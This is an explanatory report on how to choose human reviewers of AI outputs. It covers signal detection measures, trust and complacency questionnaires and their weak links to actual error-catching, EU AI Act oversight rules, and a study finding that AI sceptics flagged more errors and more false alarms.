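# Choosing people to check AI outputs: trust questionnaires, scepticism and bias in audit results

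## What checking an AI output involves and what calibrated trust means

In human review of AI outputs, a person decides whether an AI system's output is right, and sometimes corrects it, before it is used. Annotators check data labels, radiologists check scans that software has marked up, recruiters check ranked applications, and auditors check samples of a system's work. Lawmakers count on this review as a safeguard, but the European Union's data protection supervisor warned that just including a human is unlikely to stop a system from producing wrongful or harmful outcomes (EDPS, 2025).

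Some people catch far more errors than others, so whoever appoints the reviewers has to decide what to look for. They could give candidates a questionnaire on how much they trust automation, or prefer people who are already sceptical of AI. Judging either method requires a fairly exact description of what a good reviewer does.

### One task, four outcomes

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, gave 800 online workers one item each to check. Each item showed a picture and a short description of a social situation, an AI system's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the chain of reasoning behind the verdict. The worker then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The researchers knew the correct answers because they had introduced the errors themselves. They started with chains that a second AI model and two human annotators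 had found to be free of errors, then removed a necessary step from some, added a contradiction or an invented detail to others, and left the rest unchanged.

The worker can flag the reasoning or accept it, and the reasoning can be wrong or right, which makes four outcomes. Flagging a wrong output is a hit and accepting one is a miss. Flagging a right output is a false alarm, and accepting one is a correct acceptance. The workers' answers came out like this:

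| What the reasoning contained | Workers who flagged it | Workers who accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| A contradiction | 69.0% (hits) | 31.0% (misses) |
| An invented detail | 66.3% (hits) | 33.7% (misses) |
| A missing step | 39.4% (hits) | 60.6% (misses) |
| No error | 15.5% (false alarms) | 84.5% (correct acceptances) |

Each row adds up to 100%, so two numbers are enough to describe a reviewer's record on a given kind of error: the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. (Here they describe the group. Each worker saw a single item, so nobody can say from these data which workers were good at the job.)

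Research on automation calls a miss over-reliance, since the reviewer accepted something wrong, and a false alarm under-reliance. Lee and See (2004) use the older terms misuse and disuse in *Trust in automation*, a review that much of the later work builds on. Their examples of misuse include the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. One example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

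These labels describe what happened but not why. A worker who overlooked a missing step may have trusted the system too much, or may have read every line with suspicion and still not noticed the gap. The workers in Park and colleagues' study missed about 60% of the omissions and about a third of the contradictions. There is no obvious reason why the people who got omissions should have been more trusting than those who got contradictions, so most of the difference is presumably because omissions are harder to notice.

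### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent (human or machine) will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is what the person then does, and they write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". Beliefs about the system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes an action only if circumstances allow. Workload, the operator's confidence in their own skill and the effort of switching the system on can all prevent that last step.

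For example, a reviewer who thinks poorly of a system but has 300 items to clear by five o'clock may approve most of them with little checking. Another may think highly of the system and still check every figure because the employer's procedure requires it.

Park and colleagues found some evidence of a gap between workers' stated trust and their behaviour. They varied the wording of the AI's reasoning, showing some workers hedged phrases and others confident ones ("definitely", "it is evident that"). Confident wording cut the odds that a worker would flag an error by roughly two fifths compared with neutral wording, but did not change workers' ratings of their trust in the system.

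In the same study, workers who reported more trust were less likely to have detected an error (r = −0.45). This correlation gives little support to the idea that distrust helps people find errors, because workers answered the trust question last, after deciding whether the reasoning contained an error. Anyone who had just found an error had good reason to report less trust in the system that made it. Testing the idea would require measuring trust before the task, as the better questionnaire studies do.

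### Calibration takes two numbers

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can actually do. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the system's capabilities and distrust when it falls short. A trust questionnaire measures only the person's trust, so it can't show whether that trust is calibrated. A reviewer's score of 6 out of 7 may be about right for a system that is correct 98% of the time, but the same score is overtrust if the system is correct only 60% of the time. A score of 2 out of 7 can't show distrust either until someone measures the system.

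Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), complain that researchers often skip this second measurement and collect a global trust rating with no link to how the system performed on the cases at hand. In their experiment, 418 people in the UK each judged 15 AI assessments of skin lesions from one of five packages, and the AI's performance differed between packages. The researchers then calculated how far each person's ratings lay from the AI's performance on those cases. The package a participant got explained substantially more of the variation in that distance than anything the researchers had told participants about the system beforehand. Calibration also did not improve over the 15 cases. Both results are what we would expect if people's ratings hardly followed the AI's performance and good calibration was therefore largely luck.

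A reviewer whose trust is perfectly calibrated on average can still be bad at finding errors. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, and a reviewer who knows this accepts 90% of its outputs and flags the other 10% at random. Out of 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, the reviewer flags about 100 and catches about 10 of the errors. Overall reliance matches overall reliability, but the review is worthless because the flagged outputs are no more likely to be wrong than the rest. Lee and See name two qualities that this reviewer's trust lacks. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability, and specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. A reviewer needs plenty of both because the job is to distinguish between individual outputs.

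Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, accept that calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are different concepts, but observe that researchers measure them in largely the same way. A typical study varies how trustworthy the AI is, counts how often people follow it, and uses that count as a measure of either concept. This matters for choosing reviewers because if a study infers "well-calibrated trust" from what people accepted and rejected, its finding that well-calibrated people accept and reject the right things is circular.

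Benk and Sokol also object that calibration requires someone who knows which outputs are correct. They think the idea works for problems with clear boundaries and known answers, but that researchers have stretched it to decisions where no such answer exists. Whether a label fits a photograph usually has a known answer, but whom to hire often doesn't, which makes it hard to say what counts as a "hit" or a "miss" when checking a hiring recommendation.

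### Discrimination and threshold

Where there is an answer key, anyone can count a reviewer's hits and false alarms without asking about their attitudes. Signal detection theory turns those counts into two separate measures. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI.

The theory assumes that evidence is noisy. Every output gives the reviewer some impression that something is off, perhaps because of a date that doesn't fit or an odd turn of phrase. Wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average, but some wrong ones look fine and some right ones look suspicious. If the right and wrong outputs are drawn as two bell curves along a scale of suspiciousness, the curves overlap. The reviewer has to choose a cut-off on that scale and flag whatever lies beyond it.

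Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two curves. The threshold, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the point midway between them. With "wrong output" as the signal to detect, the formulas are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate))

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1 and 16% about −1. The conversion is used because percentages bunch up near 0% and 100%. A rise of 10 percentage points is a step of 0.25 on the z scale between 50% and 60%, but 1.1 between 89% and 99%.

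A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer flags right and wrong outputs equally often, as the die-roller does. A negative c means a low threshold, so the reviewer flags on thin evidence, and a positive c means that the reviewer needs more evidence before flagging. The meaning of the sign varies between papers. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses the same formulas and also calls a positive c conservative. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats taking advice as telling correct advice from incorrect, so a negative c there marks a person who tends to accept what the AI proposes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science prints the formula for c without its minus sign, although its worked example is correct only with the minus sign included.

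Two hypothetical reviewers, A and B, illustrate how the measures work. Both check the same mixture of right and wrong outputs, but A is sceptical of AI and B is favourable to it.

| Invented reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (sceptical) | 85% | 25% | 1.04 − (−0.67) = 1.71 | −0.18 |
| B (favourable) | 70% | 10% | 0.52 − (−1.28) = 1.81 | 0.38 |

A catches far more errors than B, but is slightly worse at telling faulty outputs from good ones. A gets the extra hits by flagging more of everything, including a quarter of the outputs that were fine. If B lowered the threshold for flagging until B's false-alarm rate also reached 25%, the theory predicts a hit rate of about 87%, a little above A's. Instructing B to flag more readily might be enough to produce this change.

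The percentage of correct decisions would not show any of this. If half of the outputs are wrong, A and B both decide correctly 80% of the time. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the opposite case in a test of memory for faces. One person is right 84% of the time and another 74%, but both have a d′ of about 2. The second person scores lower only because they tend to answer "old" to almost any face.

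The difference in d′ between A and B is also very small, at 0.10, and an ordinary test could not establish it. If each of them checked 100 wrong and 100 right outputs, the difference would be, by the usual approximation, only about a third of its standard error, so the test would not show which of them is better at telling right from wrong. The difference in c would be nearly four times its standard error, so the same test would show quite clearly that A objects more readily than B.

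The test must also include correct outputs. If an employer gives a candidate 25 outputs that all contain planted errors, someone who flags everything will score as well as an excellent reviewer. Perfect scores also cause a smaller technical problem, because z has no value at 0% or 100%. The usual remedy is to count 25 hits out of 25 as 24.5, a hit rate of 98%. The formulas also assume that the two bell curves are equally wide, which real data often contradict, and some researchers prefer measures that don't assume this.

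Both numbers depend on the situation as well as the person. Putting Park and colleagues' group rates into the formula gives a d′ of about 1.5 for contradictions and 0.75 for missing steps, so discrimination depends heavily on the kind of error. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, some of them with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Those who saw an AI recommendation needed less evidence to say yes than those who had no help (c was lower by 0.19 to 0.34, depending on the screen design), but accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly. Participants were looking for a theme rather than an AI error, so the result doesn't carry over directly to flagging, and 20 puzzles per person is little data for individual scores. Still, if screen layout can shift the threshold this much, a reviewer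 chosen for a low threshold may not keep it.

The confident wording in Park and colleagues' experiment may have worked the same way. The estimate of its effect combines flags on flawed reasoning with flags on sound reasoning, so it doesn't show whether the workers became worse at spotting errors or more reluctant to object.

No threshold is right for every job. *Beyond AI advice* analyses decisions made by a person with an AI adviser: a neutral threshold does best when the two are about equally accurate, and a leaning towards acceptance helps when the AI is more accurate. In a review job, the consequences of each kind of mistake also matter. Where a missed error could injure a patient and a false alarm takes two minutes of a colleague's time, A is probably the better appointment, despite slightly worse discrimination. This reasoning does not apply if an audit counts the flags as the system's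 errors, because the count would then include A's false alarms.

### What European law asks of overseers

The EU AI Act will soon regulate how some organisations choose reviewers. Two of its articles deal with this, both for systems that the law classes as high-risk. Article 14 is mainly about how companies build and supply these systems. It requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and override it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on what the system produces. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

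Neither article applies yet. The original date for uses such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement was 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, citing delays in the technical standards companies would need in order to comply. The new date for those uses is 2 December 2027, according to the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. For AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the law firm Garrigues gives 2 August 2028.

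Article 14 sets no hit rate, false-alarm rate or test for overseers. Awareness of automation bias might only lower a reviewer's threshold. Someone like B would then start to behave like A, with more hits and more false alarms but the same d′. Competence seems closer to discrimination. Benk and Miller's data offer some support for this, since participants who knew more about the task had a higher d′, and their knowledge did not affect where they set the threshold.

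## Trust and complacency questionnaires, and how well they predict behaviour

An employer could measure how well candidates tell correct outputs from wrong ones by giving them outputs with planted errors to check, but this requires an answer key and perhaps an hour of each candidate's time. A questionnaire takes minutes and needs no answer key. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) paid online workers 50 cents each to respond to 60 items. If answers like these predicted who catches errors, employers would have a very cheap way to choose reviewers.

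Researchers have mostly compared the scores, though, with what people say they would do or with how often they use an automated system. They have much less often compared the scores with the errors people catch.

### What the questionnaires contain

Two statistics come up repeatedly. Cronbach's alpha (α) measures how consistently people answer a scale's items. It normally runs from 0 to 1, and psychologists usually want at least 0.7. The correlation coefficient r runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with the other, so an r of 0.3 corresponds to 9% of the variation.

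The table lists six scales. The alphas for the first two come from *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025), and the others come from Merritt and colleagues.

| Scale | Items | Sample item | α | What researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in Automation Scale | 12 | "The system is dependable" | 0.94–0.95 | Stated intention to follow an AI system |
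| Short Trust in Automation Scale (S-TIAS) | 3 | "I can trust the AI assistant" | 0.97 | Stated intention to follow an AI system |
| Propensity to trust machines | 6 | "For the most part, I distrust machines" (reversed) | 0.89 | Trust in a particular system |
| Perfect automation schema | 10 | "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken" | 0.69 and 0.64 (two parts) | Loss of trust after an error |
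| Complacency-Potential Rating Scale | 16 | "I feel safer depositing my money at an ATM than with a human teller" | 0.74 (12 items) | Task performance and error detection |
| Its revision, the AICP-R | 10 | "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time" | 0.84 and 0.77 (two parts) | Stated intention to monitor |

Jian, Bisantz and Drury built the Trust in Automation Scale in 2000 from clusters of words that people connect with trust in machines. People rate 12 items from 1 to 7, and researchers average the ratings after reversing those for the five negative items, such as "The system is deceptive". McGrath and colleagues tested the scale on 540 people, who each read a short story about an AI system, such as an assistant that recommends phone plans. In some versions the system had served the reader well before, while in others it had recommended a plan with poor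 reception or ranked companies first because they had paid. Trust scores were about 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations higher for the good versions, and they correlated strongly with people's stated intention to follow the system's recommendations.

McGrath and colleagues then picked the three best-performing items, which are about being confident in the assistant, finding it reliable and being able to trust it. In their tests on another 362 people, this short form and the full scale gave similar results. Three near-synonyms are bound to get similar answers, which makes the short form's very high α less impressive. Nobody in these studies used an AI system or checked its work.

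The Trust in Automation Scale is about one particular system, so people can only answer it sensibly once they know that system. The other four scales in the table are about machines in general, so a candidate could fill them in at an interview.

Propensity to trust machines is the broadest of these measures. In McGrath and colleagues' first study, people with a higher propensity reported more trust in systems that had performed well (r between 0.41 and 0.67). Propensity made almost no difference among those who read about a system that had performed badly (r between −0.09 and 0.15). People's general outlook may have little effect on their trust once they have a concrete reason to doubt a system. The pattern was less clear in the second study, where the bad systems were self-serving rather than incompetent.

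The perfect automation schema is the belief that automation works flawlessly or not at all. Dzindolet and colleagues observed in 2002 that people who hold this belief lose more trust after they see a system fail. The scale that measures it has one set of items on high expectations and another on all-or-nothing thinking. In one study by Merritt's group, only the all-or-nothing items predicted the loss of trust. A reviewer who stops trusting a system after its first error might flag many correct outputs. However, in a later sample from 2019, Merritt and colleagues found that both sets of items were less internally consistent than is usually required, even after they dropped the reverse-worded items.

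Complacency, in this literature, means checking an automated system less than one should. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale in 1993. They started with 100 items about attitudes to automation, had four readers cut them to 16, and used 139 people's answers to sort the items into four groups: confidence, reliance, trust and safety. Some items are about video recorders and library card catalogues. When Merritt and colleagues gave people the 12 items printed in the original paper, the internal consistency (alpha) of the reliance, trust and safety groups was only 0.34 to 0.39, compared with 0.85 to 0.95 in 1993. Neither the four groups nor a single overall score fitted the new answers well.

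A newer scale, by Hou and colleagues (2025), is closer to everyday work with chatbots. According to Verí's *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures of competent AI use, they developed it for people who have just solved a problem with generative AI, and it distinguishes reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use. They found these four patterns in 800 responses and confirmed them in another 730, then in 1,173 responses from a second activity (overall α 0.84). An employer choosing reviewers would probably want to know about thoughtless and cautious use, but the scale relies on people describing their own conduct afterwards, and thoughtless users may not judge theirs accurately.

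(Scales of general attitudes to AI, and the scales of professional scepticism that audit researchers use, are separate instruments.)

### The monitoring items and the imagined autopilot

Merritt and colleagues revised the 1993 scale because they thought it mostly measured whether people consider automation safe and reliable. Later research describes complacency as a shift of attention, in which a busy person stops watching the automated task to get on with the manual ones. Merritt's team therefore wrote ten new items about using and watching automation, many of them about busy people, and named no particular technology so that the items would not go out of date.

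The sample was 475 workers from Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, after 25 of the original 500 were removed for careless or highly unusual answers. The ten items fell into two groups. Five are about handing work to automation when life is busy ("alleviating workload"), and five are about whether a person needs to keep an eye on it ("monitoring"). The two groups correlated at only 0.14, so someone who is happy to delegate to a machine may still watch it closely.

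The outcome was a set of five imagined situations, such as riding in a self-driving car or using the autopilot in a full passenger jet. Participants imagined that they were very busy and rated how often they would check the automation, from 1 (never) to 5 (constantly). The correlations with these ratings were:

| Scale | Correlation with intended monitoring |
|---|---|
| AICP-R, monitoring items | −0.38 |
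| Perfect automation schema, high expectations | −0.25 |
| Propensity to trust machines | −0.15 |
| Perfect automation schema, all-or-nothing thinking | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Complacency-Potential Rating Scale (1993) | −0.08 (not significant) |
| AICP-R, workload items | −0.07 (not significant) |

The abstract gives the first figure as r = −0.42, but this is a coefficient from a regression that also includes other scales. The minus sign is easy to misread, and one sentence in the paper's results has its meaning backwards. People who score high on the monitoring items think watching automation is unnecessary, and they said they would check less often.

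Among the complacency scales, only the monitoring items were clearly related to the outcome. Adding them to the other scales raised the share of variation explained from 6% to 16%.

This is encouraging for the new items, but the predictor and the outcome are almost the same question. One of the monitoring items is about watching automation carefully for errors even when busy. A few minutes later, the same person rates how often they would monitor an autopilot when busy. People who answer consistently will produce a correlation, whether or not they would look at the instruments. A correlation of 0.38 is, if anything, rather low for two questions this similar.

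Merritt and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend studies that track people's eyes or measure how long they take to notice a failure. They also note that people may be more careful in real high-stakes situations than in imagined ones. If nearly everyone watches a real autopilot closely, there is little difference between people for a questionnaire to predict.

### Tests against behaviour

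In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust and dependence, meaning using automation or following its advice. They call the average correlation across people "quite low". An earlier version of the review, the first chapter of Patton's doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023), gives the average as 0.15 in the results and 0.13 in the discussion. At 0.15, trust accounts for about 2% of the variation between people in how much they depend on automation.

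The dissertation lists 25 correlations, ranging from −0.23 to 0.71. The 0.71 comes from an experiment with six people, and another six-person experiment by the same researchers gave −0.16. The largest samples had 360 people and gave correlations of 0.30 when the automation did less of the work and 0.09 when it did more. Weighting all 25 by the number of people gives about 0.17, so small studies alone don't explain the low average.

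The true figure might be a bit lower or a bit higher. Patton notes that one paper in the set reported a significant correlation and left out the value of a non-significant one, which would make the average slightly too high. But an hour in a laboratory is a noisy measure of how someone usually behaves, and noise shrinks correlations. If half of the variation in measured dependence were noise, the correlation with people's usual dependence would be 0.15 divided by the square root of 0.5, or about 0.21, which is still small.

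A more serious problem for anyone choosing reviewers is that how much people depend on an AI doesn't measure how well they check its outputs, as the example of the reviewer who flagged 10% of outputs at random showed. Based on the 0.15 figure, trusting people seem to accept slightly more outputs, but the figure doesn't show whether they are right to accept the extra ones.

Many researchers treat trust and reliance as interchangeable despite the low correlation, probably in part because both rise when the automation gets better. Patton and Wickens found that higher reliability raised both, though trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. This comparison between systems helps predict what happens when a company replaces a poor system with a good one, but it doesn't help in choosing between two candidates who will check the same system.

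In Patton's own experiments, people used the automation more when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in doing the task themselves. Two candidates with the same score on a trust questionnaire could therefore behave quite differently if one is much more confident in their own judgement.

#### Seventeen army aviators

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 US Army aviators with an average of about 2,200 flight hours. The aviators filled in a six-item propensity scale and then did four simulator trials of about five minutes each. In each trial they had to track a target, manage resources, monitor a system and handle communications at the same time. They could hand any of these tasks to automation that was either 70% or 90% reliable. After each trial they completed the Trust in Automation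 Scale.

Aviators with a higher general propensity to trust reported more trust in this particular automation (p = 0.047). But neither score was significantly related to how long the automation was running, whether aviators switched it on unprompted, or whether they accepted a prompt to switch it on.

With 17 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation between trust and automation use were 0.3, a study of this size would miss it about four times in five. If it were 0.15, the study would miss it about nine times in ten, and an 80% chance of detecting it would require roughly 350 people. These figures treat each aviator as one observation, which is reasonable for a trait measured once per person. The result is therefore strong evidence against a very tight link between trust scores and behaviour, but it is hardly any evidence against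 a weak one and is compatible with the average in Patton's review.

The study provides better evidence about circumstances, because every aviator did every task in every trial and could be compared with themselves. They switched on the automation unprompted in 59 of 68 cases for resource management and 51 of 68 for target tracking, but in only 25 for communications and 24 for system monitoring. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they reported a higher workload. For a review job, this suggests that the length of the queue could matter more than the reviewer's temperament, though the aviators were deciding whether to use automation and never had to judge its individual outputs.

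#### Where people look

Trust may affect people's attention more than their final decisions. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention Allocation* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three eye-tracking experiments. The more people trusted the automation's performance, the less often they looked at it. Trust in how the automation worked, or in the purpose behind it, was not related to how often they looked.

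Patton's review also reports an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and monitoring, about twice the size of the correlation between trust and dependence, and Patton suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust. But that average comes from only three correlations, two of them from the same 35 people and the third from six. Patton left out a fourth study, by Pak and colleagues, because its 45 participants clicked to reveal extra information before deciding whether to accept the automation's suggestion, and clicking takes more effort than glancing. In that study, the correlation was +0.35, so the more trusting participants looked up more information. Including it shrinks the average to −0.14.

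A reviewer's work is much closer to opening the underlying information before accepting a suggestion than to glancing at a gauge. One study with 45 people can't establish that trusting people are more diligent, but it does make it risky to assume that a result about eye movements will carry over to reading documents or checking sources.

Merritt and colleagues summarise several older studies that connect attention to missed failures. In a study of air traffic control, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) found that operators who missed the automation's errors had looked less at the part of the screen that displayed the automated process. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) found that people with more trust monitored less effectively. Researchers who used the 1993 complacency scale often found that scores correlated with task performance or error detection. This is the best evidence that a questionnaire could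 identify people who miss errors, and it is more direct than anything in the 2019 validation of the revised scale.

The older findings depend a lot on the setting. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that highly and consistently reliable automation made people complacent when they had several tasks to do at once. When monitoring was their only task, the automation's reliability made no difference. A complacency score might therefore be of some use for a hospital doctor who checks AI output between phone calls, but of little use for an annotator with a single queue. Looking at the automated task is also not enough to catch its failures. Two teams tried to cure complacency by moving the task to the centre of the screen, but people still missed failures.

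Correlations also get weaker when one variable affects another only through a third. Suppose trust correlates at −0.3 with how much people look, and looking correlates at 0.5 with how many errors they catch. If trust affects the number of errors caught only through looking, the two will correlate at −0.3 × 0.5 = −0.15. The 0.5 is invented, but any realistic value gives a small correlation.

### Would better questions help?

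The people who develop these scales reasonably argue that the correlations are low because a question about machines in general poorly predicts what someone will do with one system on one task. They would expect items about monitoring, or about the specific system, to predict behaviour better.

Merritt and colleagues' results fit the first suggestion, since the monitoring items predicted behaviour far better than the general ones, but that behaviour was only imagined. Lau and colleagues (2026) developed a 13-item scale of critical thinking in AI use, with items on verifying outputs, wanting to understand them and reflecting on responsible use. Across six studies with 1,341 people, high scorers used more ways of verifying what an AI system told them. In a fact-checking task with a GPT-based assistant, they also judged more accurately whether claims were true.

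That is a real judgement task with right and wrong answers, which makes this questionnaire the most promising one for choosing reviewers. Its items measure what people do with an output rather than how much they trust AI, so someone who thinks highly of AI could still get a top score. An employer would want to know how strong the relationship is among working reviewers, and whether high scorers are better at telling true claims from false ones or just more inclined to doubt.

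Asking people how good they are with AI looks much less promising. Verí pooled three correlations between self-rated AI literacy and scores on objective tests and got 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156). All three came from one research programme, and one study had 77% of the weight, so the figure isn't settled. Still, people's descriptions of their habits may be more useful than their estimates of their skill.

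McGrath and colleagues' vignettes support the second suggestion, to ask about the specific system. In their first study, age, gender, education and propensity to trust machines together explained 14% of the variation in people's intentions for the self-driving car, and only 1% and 4% for the other two systems. Adding trust in the particular system raised this to more than 70% for all three. But "I can trust the AI assistant" and "I would follow the system's recommendation" are again nearly the same statement, and participants gave both ratings right after reading the same story.

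Specific questions lose their advantage over general ones when the aim is to predict behaviour. Ranes and colleagues asked aviators about the specific automation minutes after they had used it, and the answers predicted its use no better than the general propensity scale did. Among the 35 people in Patton's monitoring data, monitoring correlated about equally with general disposition to trust (−0.25) and with trust in the situation at hand (−0.27). Both samples are small, so a moderate advantage for specific questions could still exist, but it is too early to rely on one.

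Candidates also can't say how much they trust a particular system until they have worked with it for a while, and by then the employer can judge them by their decisions instead.

*Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger planned experiment, with about 100 participants, on whether propensity to trust and similar traits predict how well people's trust and reliance match a system's capability. Participants will share a sorting game with a robot that can handle 20%, 50% or 80% of the pieces in time. This would be a better test of calibration than most, but it would not test reviewing, because the robot never misplaces a piece and so there are no errors to catch.

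### What an employer would gain

Suppose scores on a questionnaire have a correlation of r with performance, and an employer appoints the top-scoring quarter of candidates. How much better will these reviewers be than the whole pool of candidates?

If the scores follow a normal curve, the cut-off for the top quarter is 0.67 standard deviations above the average. The mean score of the people above it is the height of the curve at that point (0.318) divided by the share of candidates selected (0.25), which comes to 1.27 standard deviations above the average. Performance follows the questionnaire score only in part: on average, a candidate who scores one standard deviation above the mean performs r standard deviations above the mean. So the expected gain is

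gain = 1.27 × r standard deviations of performance.

In a hypothetical pool, candidates catch an average of 60 out of 100 planted errors, with a standard deviation of 10 between candidates.

| Correlation with performance (r) | Gain in standard deviations | Errors caught out of 100 | Appointees who are better than the pool's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60.0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 61.3 | 55% |
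| 0.3 | 0.38 | 63.8 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 66.4 | 76% |

At r = 0.1, the employer turns away three out of four candidates to catch about one more error in every hundred, and 45% of the people appointed are below the average of the original pool. At r = 0.3, the gain is noticeable, but more than a third of the appointees are still below average. For a large operation, even the smaller gain might justify using a short questionnaire. If a company's reviewers check a million outputs and 100,000 of them are wrong, raising the detection rate by 1.3 percentage points would catch about 1,300 more errors.

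It is hard to know which row applies, because neither Merritt and colleagues' 0.38 nor Patton's 0.15 is a correlation with catching errors. The first is with imagined monitoring, and the second is with using automation or agreeing with it. For the trust scales, a correlation with catching errors of between 0 and 0.2 seems a fair guess. The verification scale by Lau and colleagues may well do better.

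Any correlation would probably also be weaker if the questionnaires were used to select real job applicants. The online workers in these studies had nothing to gain from one answer or another, but an applicant can easily guess which answer an employer wants when asked whether monitoring automation is a waste of time. Applicants for review work may also be more alike than the general public, and a questionnaire predicts less in a group whose members are alike.

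Finally, the formula doesn't distinguish extra hits due to better discrimination from those due to a lower threshold for flagging errors. Suppose the candidates in the example have a false-alarm rate of 15%, and a distrust questionnaire correlates 0.3 with their hit rate only because distrustful people have a lower threshold. Appointing the most distrustful quarter raises the hit rate from 60% to 63.8%, as in the table, but with discrimination unchanged, the false-alarm rate also rises to about 17.5%. In a batch of 1,000 outputs of which 100 are wrong, the new reviewers would catch about four more errors and wrongly flag about 22 more correct outputs.

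## An experiment in which AI sceptics caught more errors

In one experiment, a short questionnaire on attitudes to AI predicted who caught errors. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) had 2,784 online workers check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants with less favourable attitudes to AI caught more of the wrong figures and made more correct decisions overall, but they also flagged more figures that were right.

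The researchers measured attitudes a week before the task, so the responses can't be a reaction to errors that people had just found, whereas the trust ratings in Park and colleagues' study could be. The researchers also had an answer key, so we can estimate whether the sceptics were better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones or just flagged more.

### Ten tables of emissions data

Each screen showed a table of greenhouse gas emissions and a sentence with one value from it. One example gave a company's Scope 3 emissions for 2020 as 533, "according to the AI", and asked whether this was correct. The participant had to find the Scope 3 row and the 2020 column, compare the number there with 533, and choose "correct" or "incorrect".

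The rules at the bottom of the screen required each value to cover the whole company, be an absolute amount in tonnes of CO2 or its equivalent, and belong to the right scope. Scope 1 is direct emissions from a company's operations, Scope 2 is emissions from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 is other indirect emissions along its value chain.

The researchers wrote the values themselves, and no AI took part. They copied the kinds of mistake that language models had made with similar tables in earlier work. Some values were for the wrong year or scope, some had a wrong digit, and some broke the rules. Experts had already established the right answers.

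The experiment had three treatments with two versions each, and the researchers assigned participants at random to one of the eight combinations:

- Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they flagged one as wrong. The others only had to flag it.
- For half, the AI's values for the first three tables were all right. For the others, they were all wrong.
- Half saw an offer of a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10%, on top of the £1.95 that everyone earned for the task.

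Everyone saw the same ten tables, but the researchers scored only the last seven because the first three were part of the treatment. Four of the seven values were wrong and three were right, so someone who accepted everything would be correct 43% of the time and someone who flagged everything 57%. The participants were correct about 67% of the time, which is not much better than flagging everything.

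### The attitude scale

The six attitude questions come from *Measuring public opinion towards artificial intelligence* by Novotny, Weber and colleagues (2025). They tested the scale on 1,001 people in Germany and 3,091 in the United States, and found that the six items measure a single attitude, how favourably a person views AI in general. People with higher scores were more willing to accept several specific uses of AI and tended to be more digitally competent.

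Beck and colleagues had participants answer each item on a seven-point scale and averaged the answers. A "sceptic" in their results is someone who scored lower than most other participants, and who may still be mildly positive about AI. The scale's developers also intended it for a different use, which their LMU Munich project page, *Measuring attitudes towards AI*, describes as large survey panels that inform policy. A scale can be precise enough to compare groups of thousands but too imprecise to rank two job candidates.

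### Fewer misses and more false alarms

Beck and colleagues divided the participants who had attitude scores into quartiles. The two quartiles with less favourable attitudes to AI flagged more values than the other two. They missed fewer errors and raised more false alarms, but were more accurate overall. The pattern remained in regressions that controlled for sex, ethnicity, age and time spent on the task. Before running the study, the researchers had registered the hypothesis that attitudes would matter, so they didn't find the link by searching the data.

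Beck's doctoral dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), gives the regression coefficients, in log-odds, from an earlier version of the analysis that split participants at the median attitude score instead of into quartiles. For a reference participant in the half less favourable to AI, the miss rate is 1/(1 + e^0.775), or 32%. Being in the more favourable half adds 0.323 to the log-odds of a miss, which raises the miss rate to 1/(1 + e^0.452), or 39%.

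The same conversion for false alarms supplies the other number needed for d′ and c:

| Participants | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
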